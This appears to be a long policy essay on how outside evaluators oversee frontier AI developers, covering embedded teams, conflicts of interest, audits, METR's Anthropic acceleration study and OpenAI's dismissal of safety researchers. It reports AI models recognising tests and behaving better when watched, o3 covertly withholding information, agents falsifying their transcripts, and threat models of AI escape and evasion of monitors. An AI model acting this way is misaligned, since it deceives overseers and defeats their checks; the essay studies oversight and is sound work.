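Frontier developers employ many of the people who do the same kind of work as embedded evaluators, and can usually pay more than a non-profit. An evaluator who hopes to join one may avoid making enemies there, even if nobody at the company has offered a job.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the evaluator may not work for the company. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job or consulting work with a bank they have supervised. Senior audit staff cannot take senior financial roles at a client within a year of auditing it.

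The host company has a strong reason to enforce a ban on evaluators joining a rival, because that ban protects its secrets. It has much less reason to enforce a ban on evaluators joining its own staff, because it would be turning away recruits who already know its systems. That ban protects the evaluators' independence, so their own organisation, or the law, has to enforce it.

Charnock and colleagues warn that cooling-off periods limit people's careers and make evaluators harder to recruit. This is a serious drawback when there are only a few frontier developers. A researcher who had worked inside two of them within a year could be barred from both, and possibly from their competitors.

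The evaluator could make the restriction easier to accept by paying people while they wait. Suppose two members of a six-person team leave each year and each receives a full salary for the next 12 months. The evaluator would then pay eight salaries for six people's work, a third more than before. It could offset some of this expense by having the departing researchers work on projects unrelated to their former host.

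Making evaluation a more attractive career would also help. Leicht thinks official recognition would show leading researchers that they could have at least as much influence outside a company as on its safety team. Researchers who believed that would have less reason to leave evaluation work.

Some conflicts come from past jobs rather than future ones. A former employee may still own shares in the company or have close friends there. Charnock and colleagues oppose excluding everyone with such connections because too few experts would remain, so they rely more on disclosure. They cite the rules for American audit firms, which must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Disclosure takes little effort and works even in a tiny field. It lets the evaluator keep a shareholder off the team and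 lets readers judge any remaining conflicts, though it doesn't remove the bias.

### Growing used to the staff

Evaluators can also lose their independence without wanting anything from the company. Suppose an alarm goes off every few days, and each time an engineer explains that it is a harmless bug. After six months, the evaluator may stop opening the records. The engineer may be sincere, and the evaluator may not notice that her standards have changed.

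The first embedded reviews lasted between six days and three weeks, which is too short to show whether evaluators lose their independence inside AI companies. METR's standing team at Anthropic will be a better test. One warning sign would be a growing number of problems that the team first investigated but later accepted as normal.

There is a good argument for choosing evaluators who have a lot in common with the staff. Leicht says government officials would not know the companies' language or culture and could not tell which remarks were jokes. Evaluators from the same professional circles can understand what they see and persuade people to talk. An evaluator who knows too little can also do as much damage as one who is too friendly with the staff. The Davis-Besse inspector who was reportedly shown photographs of the acid on the reactor lid said he would not have thought them significant.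 A more suspicious inspector with the same knowledge might have missed the danger too.

Leicht accepts that the familiarity that produces good conversations also makes evaluators less willing to confront their hosts. The aim is to keep their expertise while limiting their loyalty to the company. Rotation limits loyalty by replacing evaluators before they become too comfortable, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year posting, a twelfth of a three-year posting, and less than 4 per cent of the seven years allowed to a US nuclear resident inspector.

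Short postings also require many people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports. If it replaced all six members of its Anthropic team every year, it would need 24 people over four years, or roughly half of its present staff, many of whom would not have the right skills. Replacing two people a year would be easier and would always leave someone who remembered why the team made earlier decisions.

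Sending evaluators from one developer to another would make better use of their experience, but it would increase the risk to trade secrets. The companies might then demand a waiting period between postings, which would leave even fewer evaluators available.

Accenture may find it easier to rotate staff because it is much larger, provided it trains enough specialists outside Faculty. So although it has the greater commercial conflict, it could be better placed to keep its staff from growing too close to Anthropic's.

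Where there are too few people for rotation, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the team's findings. These reviewers would not know the engineers and could ask why the team had called a fault minor. They should also see the findings the team dropped, because a captured team might leave its most important discovery out of the draft.

METR would need an exception from Anthropic to do this fully, because under the arrangement announced in October, METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic could let one or two named reviewers read the evidence in its offices under the same confidentiality rules. This would take much less staff time than rotation and add little to the risk of a leak.

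### Would a legal mandate make evaluators tougher?

Leicht thinks capture is a bigger problem while developers can choose whether to have evaluators at all. If the government required developers to accept evaluation, he argues, evaluators could become more adversarial, even if they lost some of the staff's goodwill, because their authority would no longer depend on it.

This is a strong argument about access, because a team that the company cannot expel doesn't have to worry about being invited back. Andrew Freedman of Fathom made a similar point about money, telling CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to rely on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom has an interest in this debate, since it helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions for government-licensed evaluators.

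In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Official approval could keep out the worst evaluators, but developers could still look for the most lenient one if they were free to choose and pay any approved organisation. To prevent this, the state or an independent body would have to assign evaluators to companies. That requires enough evaluators to choose from, and the field is so small that the same few teams might keep returning to the same companies.

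Legal authority does not guarantee that regulators will use it, either. The NRC dropped its shutdown order for Davis-Besse, and Federal Reserve staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks before Silicon Valley Bank failed. An AI evaluator backed by the government could face similar pressure if officials worried more about slowing the industry than about the team's warning.

Leicht expects evaluators to keep some blind spots even with a mandate, rotation and a larger field. He therefore wants the government to oversee them, which would require some of the expertise it now lacks. He calls this an open problem, but thinks checking evaluators would be somewhat easier than checking the training of frontier models.

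## How do embedded teams compare with lighter forms of outside review and support?

Evaluators who don't work in a company's offices have fewer chances to befriend its staff, and they can review more companies. Until 2026, nearly all outside review of frontier developers took this lighter form. Outsiders tested models remotely, read companies' documents or checked their procedures, and some helped the companies' own researchers instead of judging them. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. It had much of the information an embedded team would want but no permanent position at the company, so its work is a good test of what having one adds.

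### Testing a model before its release

In 2024, two government bodies, now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They measured its ability in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also found that publicly known tricks got past its safeguards in most cases, and the public learned this from a source other than Anthropic.

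Such tests take days or weeks, so one organisation can test several companies' models in a year. They are good at showing what a model can do, since completing a difficult task proves the ability, but worse at showing how it will behave elsewhere, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment, published on 16 November 2026, in which AI agents explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

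### Access to a model's internals

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need to see inside the model to deal with this problem. A white-box tester can read a model's answers and also study its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), or change them and see how the answer changes.

Apollo had already done something similar in a joint project with OpenAI, in which researchers could edit the o3 model's written reasoning. They measured how often o3 acted covertly, for example by withholding information it should have disclosed. When they removed reasoning about possibly being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In the reverse experiment, adding such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A tester who could not edit the reasoning might have seen only about half of the covert behaviour.

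Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic also analysed the model's activations and found signs that it recognised a test without saying so 6.5 per cent of the time.

Apollo therefore wants outside testers to have a model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to train the model further. They should also have any method the company has for making a model treat a test as real. In general, they should get whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show the outside testers don't need it. Apollo tests models for developers, so it has an interest in better access, but it could not have run its o3 experiment without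 that access.

Outside testers with complete access to a model still learn little about the company that develops it, and giving them that access makes the company more worried about leaks. Apollo suggests isolated computing environments for the most sensitive work. If the company runs these on its own premises, the testers lose much of the convenience of working remotely and might as well ask to be embedded.

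### Questionnaires and document reviews

Outside evaluators can learn about a company by requesting information from it. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. METR would combine the results into regular public reports on whether the industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI. For this, METR would use tests of the most advanced models, evidence of their real-world effects, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies.

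The *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot for this method, covered four competitors at once, which a team embedded at one of them could not have done. Answering questions is also a much smaller commitment for a company than hosting a team, so reluctant companies are more likely to agree to it.

The weakness of a questionnaire is that METR has to rely on the company's answers, which can mislead even when they are honest. OpenAI, for example, had reported a far smaller unmonitored share of its traffic than Rein and Kaufman estimated from inside the company. The two figures may count different traffic, but a questionnaire might have produced only the lower one.

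In a document review, evaluators judge whether a company's own argument supports its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted draft as well as the public one. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

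A light outside review can still be sharply critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how staff used its model. METR thought the results were weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic planned some changes, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took them into account and reached the same verdict.

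METR could show that Anthropic's argument was weak, but it could not calculate how fast the research was speeding up, because the document lacked the necessary evidence. The review also left out Claude Mythos Preview, where the danger was likely to be greater, because Anthropic's claims covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

### Periodic audits

A periodic auditor checks the company against a written standard. AI companies already undergo modest audits of this kind. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Such certificates usually last three years, with a smaller check every year. They show that a company has procedures for identifying and managing risks, but an auditor can confirm that a procedure exists without learning whether a particular monitor works.

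Brundage and colleagues want audits that go much further. The first of their four assurance levels corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. The auditors would check for misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope is broader than that of any of OpenAI's embedded projects.

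Annual visits are too infrequent to cover some of the work that needs oversight. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and an audit that ended in June would have missed all three.

Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of audits to the subject. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. This would fix much of the problem, but it would also make auditors much more like an embedded team, because they would need permanent access to some systems and someone available to investigate when the software detected a change.

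Audits have a clearer advantage in independence. A common standard makes it harder for a company to narrow the questions to get favorable answers, and Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. By contrast, the terms for the embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiated separately.

### Eleven weeks on Anthropic's research speed

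In August, METR examined automated research again, this time with far better access. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years' progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

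Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is about 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. In a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

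Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trained them, and figures on computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring the acceleration met often with METR's team, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. According to METR's account, which thezvi quotes, this was more access to such data than Anthropic had ever offered.

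METR still saw only what Anthropic chose to share. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. METR described the information it received as "relatively narrow". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

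The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, and either could explain the gap.

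METR also considered interviews, surveys and evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Research also involves tasks that are hard to specify, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and progress on those may be slower.

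### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution.

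This attribution is weaker than the estimate of the pace, because METR could not rerun the year without AI. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible causes, but says they could not explain why the acceleration lasted. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

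In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for it to run, and the result may be useless.

According to ETV Bharat, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic researchers did describe early signs of such contributions. METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it might have published a different answer if it had stopped after five weeks.

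### What inside access added

thezvi argues that a reader who had only the public models could have attributed their progress to a single jump with Claude Mythos. The newer, unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, but anyone who waited for Anthropic to release its models had no access to them.

The results surprised experts who had followed the companies from outside for years, and they changed their minds when they saw, or read about, the internal data. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, though thezvi thinks they should have predicted the results.

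METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

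In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credited the investigation to her colleagues, read the results as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

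METR needed months of access to estimate the pace in October, but only the private document to find how the two versions of the August report differed. Companies could therefore make ordinary document reviews much more useful by always supplying the unredacted version, as Anthropic also did in 2025.

### Why readers could not check the result

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what was removed.

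Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes would give competitors "a roadmap" and make the danger worse. This is a good reason to keep some of the evidence from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from everyone else. Thezvi suggests that Congress should demand the full report. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors send unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, which would allow more people to check the evidence without publishing details that could speed up competitors' research.

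Embedding a team at Anthropic would not have solved this problem by itself. Anthropic has narrower redaction rights over METR's embedded team, but those rights might still cover some evidence about research speed, because it is so commercially sensitive.

It's also unclear how Anthropic would have responded to a finding that hurt its business. The company was about to go public when METR reported, and investors may have been pleased that it was making two years' progress in one. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable model would have been a harder test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's tolerance for unwelcome conclusions.

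McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work would be exempt.

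Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company keeps to these dates, and that it decides for itself which work counts as safety. METR's 11-week investigation had ended a month earlier, so it could not check either point. The embedded team should be in a much better position, because it could check when training jobs started, ask which projects had used a new model during the 14 days, and read the code of any that claimed the exemption.

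### Help for the company's own researchers

Unlike the three organisations assessing OpenAI, Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own staff. This help could improve safety a good deal. For example, if Goodfire found a better way to recognise when a model thinks it is in a test, OpenAI's researchers could use it to find out which of their reassuring test results were misleading. Apollo Research reports that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common when Anthropic suppressed such awareness inside Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that OpenAI's researchers would learn something from this method.

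Support also avoids many of the disputes that come with oversight. Researchers can discuss unfinished ideas and embarrassing failures with a partner who is there to help, and the company has little reason to make its work look better than it is. If the partner finds a fault, staff may be able to fix it quickly without arguing over a public report.

But the public cannot count such a project as a check on the company. If OpenAI used Goodfire's method, found that its best model was deceiving its testers, and released the model anyway, somebody would need the authority to report it. A supporting organisation may have no mandate to tell outsiders about the failure, and may not even know about it, because it can finish building a tool without seeing the company's results.

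Combining the two jobs also creates a conflict of interest, because an organisation that helps design a monitor has a reason to rate it highly later. Financial auditing has the same problem, and American rules forbid auditors to provide listed clients with certain services, such as bookkeeping, whose results they would then audit. An AI company could similarly ask one organisation to help build a monitor and another to test it, but with so few specialists, it may have to settle for separate people in the same organisation.

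Oversight can still help the company. David Rein's exercise at Anthropic gave the company material for improving its monitors, but the exercise counts as oversight because METR could report the failures publicly.

### More companies or a closer look

The table compares the lighter arrangements with a permanent embedded team. Most entries are judgements, and the terms of a particular agreement could change them.

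| | Cost in outside staff | Questions it answers best | Risk of a staged picture | Speed after an incident | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote testing | Days or weeks per model | What can the model do? | High if the model recognises tests | Fast if the model is still available | Good distance, but usually needs an invitation |
| Access to internals | Weeks per model | Does it behave differently when it suspects a test? | Lower for the model, unchanged for the company | Fast if the tools are ready | Similar to remote testing |
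| Questionnaires and document review | Weeks per company | Does the company's argument hold up? | High, because the company supplies the evidence | Slow, because the company must first write its account | Good distance, weak on facts |
| Periodic audit | Weeks or months per visit | Does the company follow a standard? | Moderate, because it can prepare | Slow unless an incident triggers a visit | Strong if the company cannot pick a lenient auditor |
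| METR's 11-week investigation | About 28 person-weeks | How large is a trend, and what is causing it? | Moderate, because the company selects the data | Slow if terms must be agreed first | Unpaid, but dependent on access |
| Technical support | Depends on the project | How can staff fix a problem? | Low, because the company wants help | Fast if the partner is already at work | Weak as a check |
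| Permanent embedded team | About 300 person-weeks a year for six people | What is happening in live systems, and do repairs last? | Lowest if the team can look without warning | Same day if its mandate covers incidents | Most exposed to familiarity |

Lighter review takes less staff time than an embedded team. A full-time team of six uses 300 person-weeks a year, which would be enough for METR to carry out nearly 11 investigations the size of the one at Anthropic, or almost two a year at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

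Spreading reviews across companies matters most when nobody knows which company has the worst problem. Suppose one of six companies has a dangerous fault. An embedded team at that company has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, but a team placed at one of the six at random has only about a 13 per cent chance. A lighter review that covered all six would do better, even with only a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault. The companies that invite embedded teams may also be the ones that need them least.

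This argument fails if the lighter review cannot detect the fault. Remote questioning of Claude would be very unlikely to have exposed the subagent bug, and a questionnaire would have done so only if somebody at Anthropic already knew about it. If reviewers have almost no chance of finding such a fault, visiting more companies barely helps. Lighter review can also miss problems that nobody planned to look for. The Hugging Face investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified their transcripts, so they could not have included this in the questions they agreed on with OpenAI at the start.

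An embedded team can also begin work much sooner after an incident. After the Hugging Face attack ended, 16 days passed before the outside investigators and OpenAI agreed on their questions. As soon as OpenAI realised what had happened, a team that already had laptops, permissions and a mandate to investigate could have asked it to preserve the relevant records and the model behind most of the attack.

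Lighter review keeps reviewers at a greater distance from the company, but this advantage is easy to overrate. Remote testers won't become friends with engineers at the next desk, but they may still need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model. METR reached its bluntest verdict on an Anthropic document in a review with little access, and its embedded team has not yet published anything to compare with it. To test whether working inside Anthropic has softened its judgement, METR could have colleagues outside the team review the next risk report separately, then publish both verdicts.

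## Could a few safety-minded employees do the job instead?

A company's safety researchers already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for, and they can fix the problems they find. If a handful of them could keep a careless company reasonably safe, it would matter less whether the company let outsiders in. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described such a group in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025).

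### Ten people and a careless company

Shlegeris distinguishes four situations by how much a developer will do to prevent harm from misaligned models. The most careful developer makes a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that its AI is safe enough. He takes this to mean a chance below 1 per cent that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and below 5 per cent if the model tries pretty hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will meet this standard, and thinks it more likely that even reasonable developers will be too rushed to take such care. A rushed and unreasonable developer is also bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. In the most extreme case, a developer is fighting a war for survival and considers losing control to its AI no worse than losing to the enemy.

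His ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. The company talks about AI risk now and then, but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models might scheme against it. The ten have some freedom to start projects but almost no influence over other people's. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

This limits them to measures that need few resources and are easy to comply with. Shlegeris imagines the group having about 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The company will remove a safeguard that makes other people's work harder, so anything that affects other teams has to be very simple. The ten can use complicated methods within their own team. For example, they could review records of what agents have done without asking engineers to change how they work.

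Shlegeris gives these employees three jobs. They can gather concrete evidence of the danger, which might persuade others to take it more seriously. They can add basic safeguards that make an escape or another disaster less likely. And they can do alignment research, with the goal of producing a model they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with important decisions.

He expects many more worried people outside the company than inside it, and wants the outsiders to develop methods that the ten can use on a small budget. If one careless company is well ahead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader could adopt. If several companies are about level, the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and let others do the more widely useful research.

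### Would the company let them?

Zac, a commenter on the post, thought Shlegeris greatly overestimated the influence and resources of such staff. Another commenter, Rohin, objected that almost anything useful disturbs other people's work, since even asking a colleague for information takes up that colleague's time. He also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would achieve much.

They also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. Ten people are 1 per cent of a staff of 1,000 researchers. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure to 3 per cent argued that some of the group's projects would be so obviously sensible that it could get more than its proportional share. Rohin would lower the figure to perhaps 0.3 per cent, because he expected the company to value the group's work less than other researchers' work. On a cluster of 100,000 chips,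 each priced at $2 an hour, 3 per cent is worth $144,000 a day and 0.3 per cent is worth $14,400. Rohin thought the group could do useful safety work even with 0.3 per cent.

OpenAI's history gives some support to the pessimists. The company promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, complained on leaving in 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike's researchers may still have had more than 3 per cent of the company's computing power, but they had a public promise behind them, which the ten employees would lack.

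Shlegeris appears to be the commenter who replied to Rohin. He conceded that some of the ten would need persistence and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. But he was thinking mainly of safeguards for internal use, and suspected that Rohin was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Rohin accepted that the group could probably monitor internal use after the fact, especially if it also produced analyses the company found useful. This matters because Anthropic relies partly on monitoring of that kind. David Rein's exercise there shows why the people who build a monitor need someone else to attack it.

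Another commenter thought the ten might struggle even with measures that need few resources. The company could keep each team's information separate, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most important work to a small trusted group that excluded them.

Safety-minded employees may also leave. Zac had the impression that only one or two safety researchers had quit a leading company to protest against its safety policies. Another participant answered that about six had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they quit. A former OpenAI employee said he left partly because he distrusted the leadership, not because of the company's safety policies. In a reply that appears to be his, Shlegeris said most of the people he had talked to left because they found their company unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises safety staff to stay if their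 company has very few of them. But his plan needs people who can tolerate such a company for years, and if they leave, their reasons make little difference to the safeguards that remain.

There are now more worried employees than in his scenario. In July 2026, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, who signed it while at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers. That many people could do far more than ten, but few of them are employed to work on safety, and signing a letter is much easier than getting a company to change its systems.

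### What each can do that the other can't

At OpenAI, employees have greater technical reach than the assessors, who are confined to particular projects. The difference is smaller at Anthropic, because METR's team sees roughly what the company's risk assessors see. An employee may also have watched a system develop for years and remember why somebody added an odd exception to a monitor. But employees of a large company often know little about other teams' work, while an embedded team with a broad mandate can follow a problem across teams.

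Only employees can build the repair, as Anthropic's engineers did after METR's researcher found the subagent bug.

Outside evaluators can publish more freely than employees, at least when they have good terms. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without approval, while an employee usually needs the company's permission to reveal confidential evidence. Employees may be freer to share their opinions. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Tomek Korbak wrote publicly, while still employed at OpenAI, that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mikita Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Readers could learn from these statements that two well-placed researchers were worried, but not what they had seen.

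A company that dislikes an outside evaluator's questions can end the agreement, but the evaluator still has a job at METR or Apollo. An employee who asks the same questions can be fired, losing salary, access and colleagues at once.

Loyalty is harder to compare. Employees often own shares in the company, so they may lose money if a warning delays a profitable model. Transformer reports that Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. Few people can afford to do that. Outside evaluators can also become too friendly with a company, but their pay need not depend on its success. An employee's loyalty can be useful, because managers may accept criticism from a colleague that they would dismiss as hostile from an outsider.

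Employees and evaluators therefore need each other, and they must be able to talk. Employees can tell evaluators where to look and fix the problems evaluators find, and evaluators can publish what employees can't.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had spent the summer working with people outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and had argued internally that METR might not get enough access. Balesni was trying to get developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning.

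The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

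On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

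Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

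OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement on 9 October, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" that their public letter had not mentioned, but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

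Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in tracing a leak about its model designs, and disappearing messages removed a record that might have settled the question. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which is plausible. The company could have strong evidence that it hasn't published. But it has asked its remaining staff to trust an explanation that doesn't make clear which contacts with evaluators are safe.

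In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI included METR in the November agreements, but the three still considered those agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

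The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Apollo's list of approved employees partly meets this request, but it does little for employees who aren't on it.

### Whom the law lets employees tell

Employers in California can usually dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The state's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers, mainly those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

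This protection depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An outside evaluator is none of these, even one who works in the company's office on a company laptop. Federal trade-secret law similarly protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't mention disclosures to private evaluators.

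Balesni would therefore have a better claim to protection for his conversations with a senior executive than for his messages to Greenblatt. Even for those conversations, he might have to show that a design that hides a model's reasoning is a specific and substantial danger, and researchers still disagree about how dangerous it is.

Legislators could close much of the gap by adding approved evaluators to the people employees can safely tell. Until they do, a developer could promise in its contract with the evaluators not to punish staff for answering their questions in good faith. The promise would need to cover trade secrets relevant to the review, or the company could still treat an honest answer as a leak. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but the Journal notes that the company excludes model architectures from those conversations, and these were the main subject of OpenAI's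 leak investigation.

### When staff stop talking

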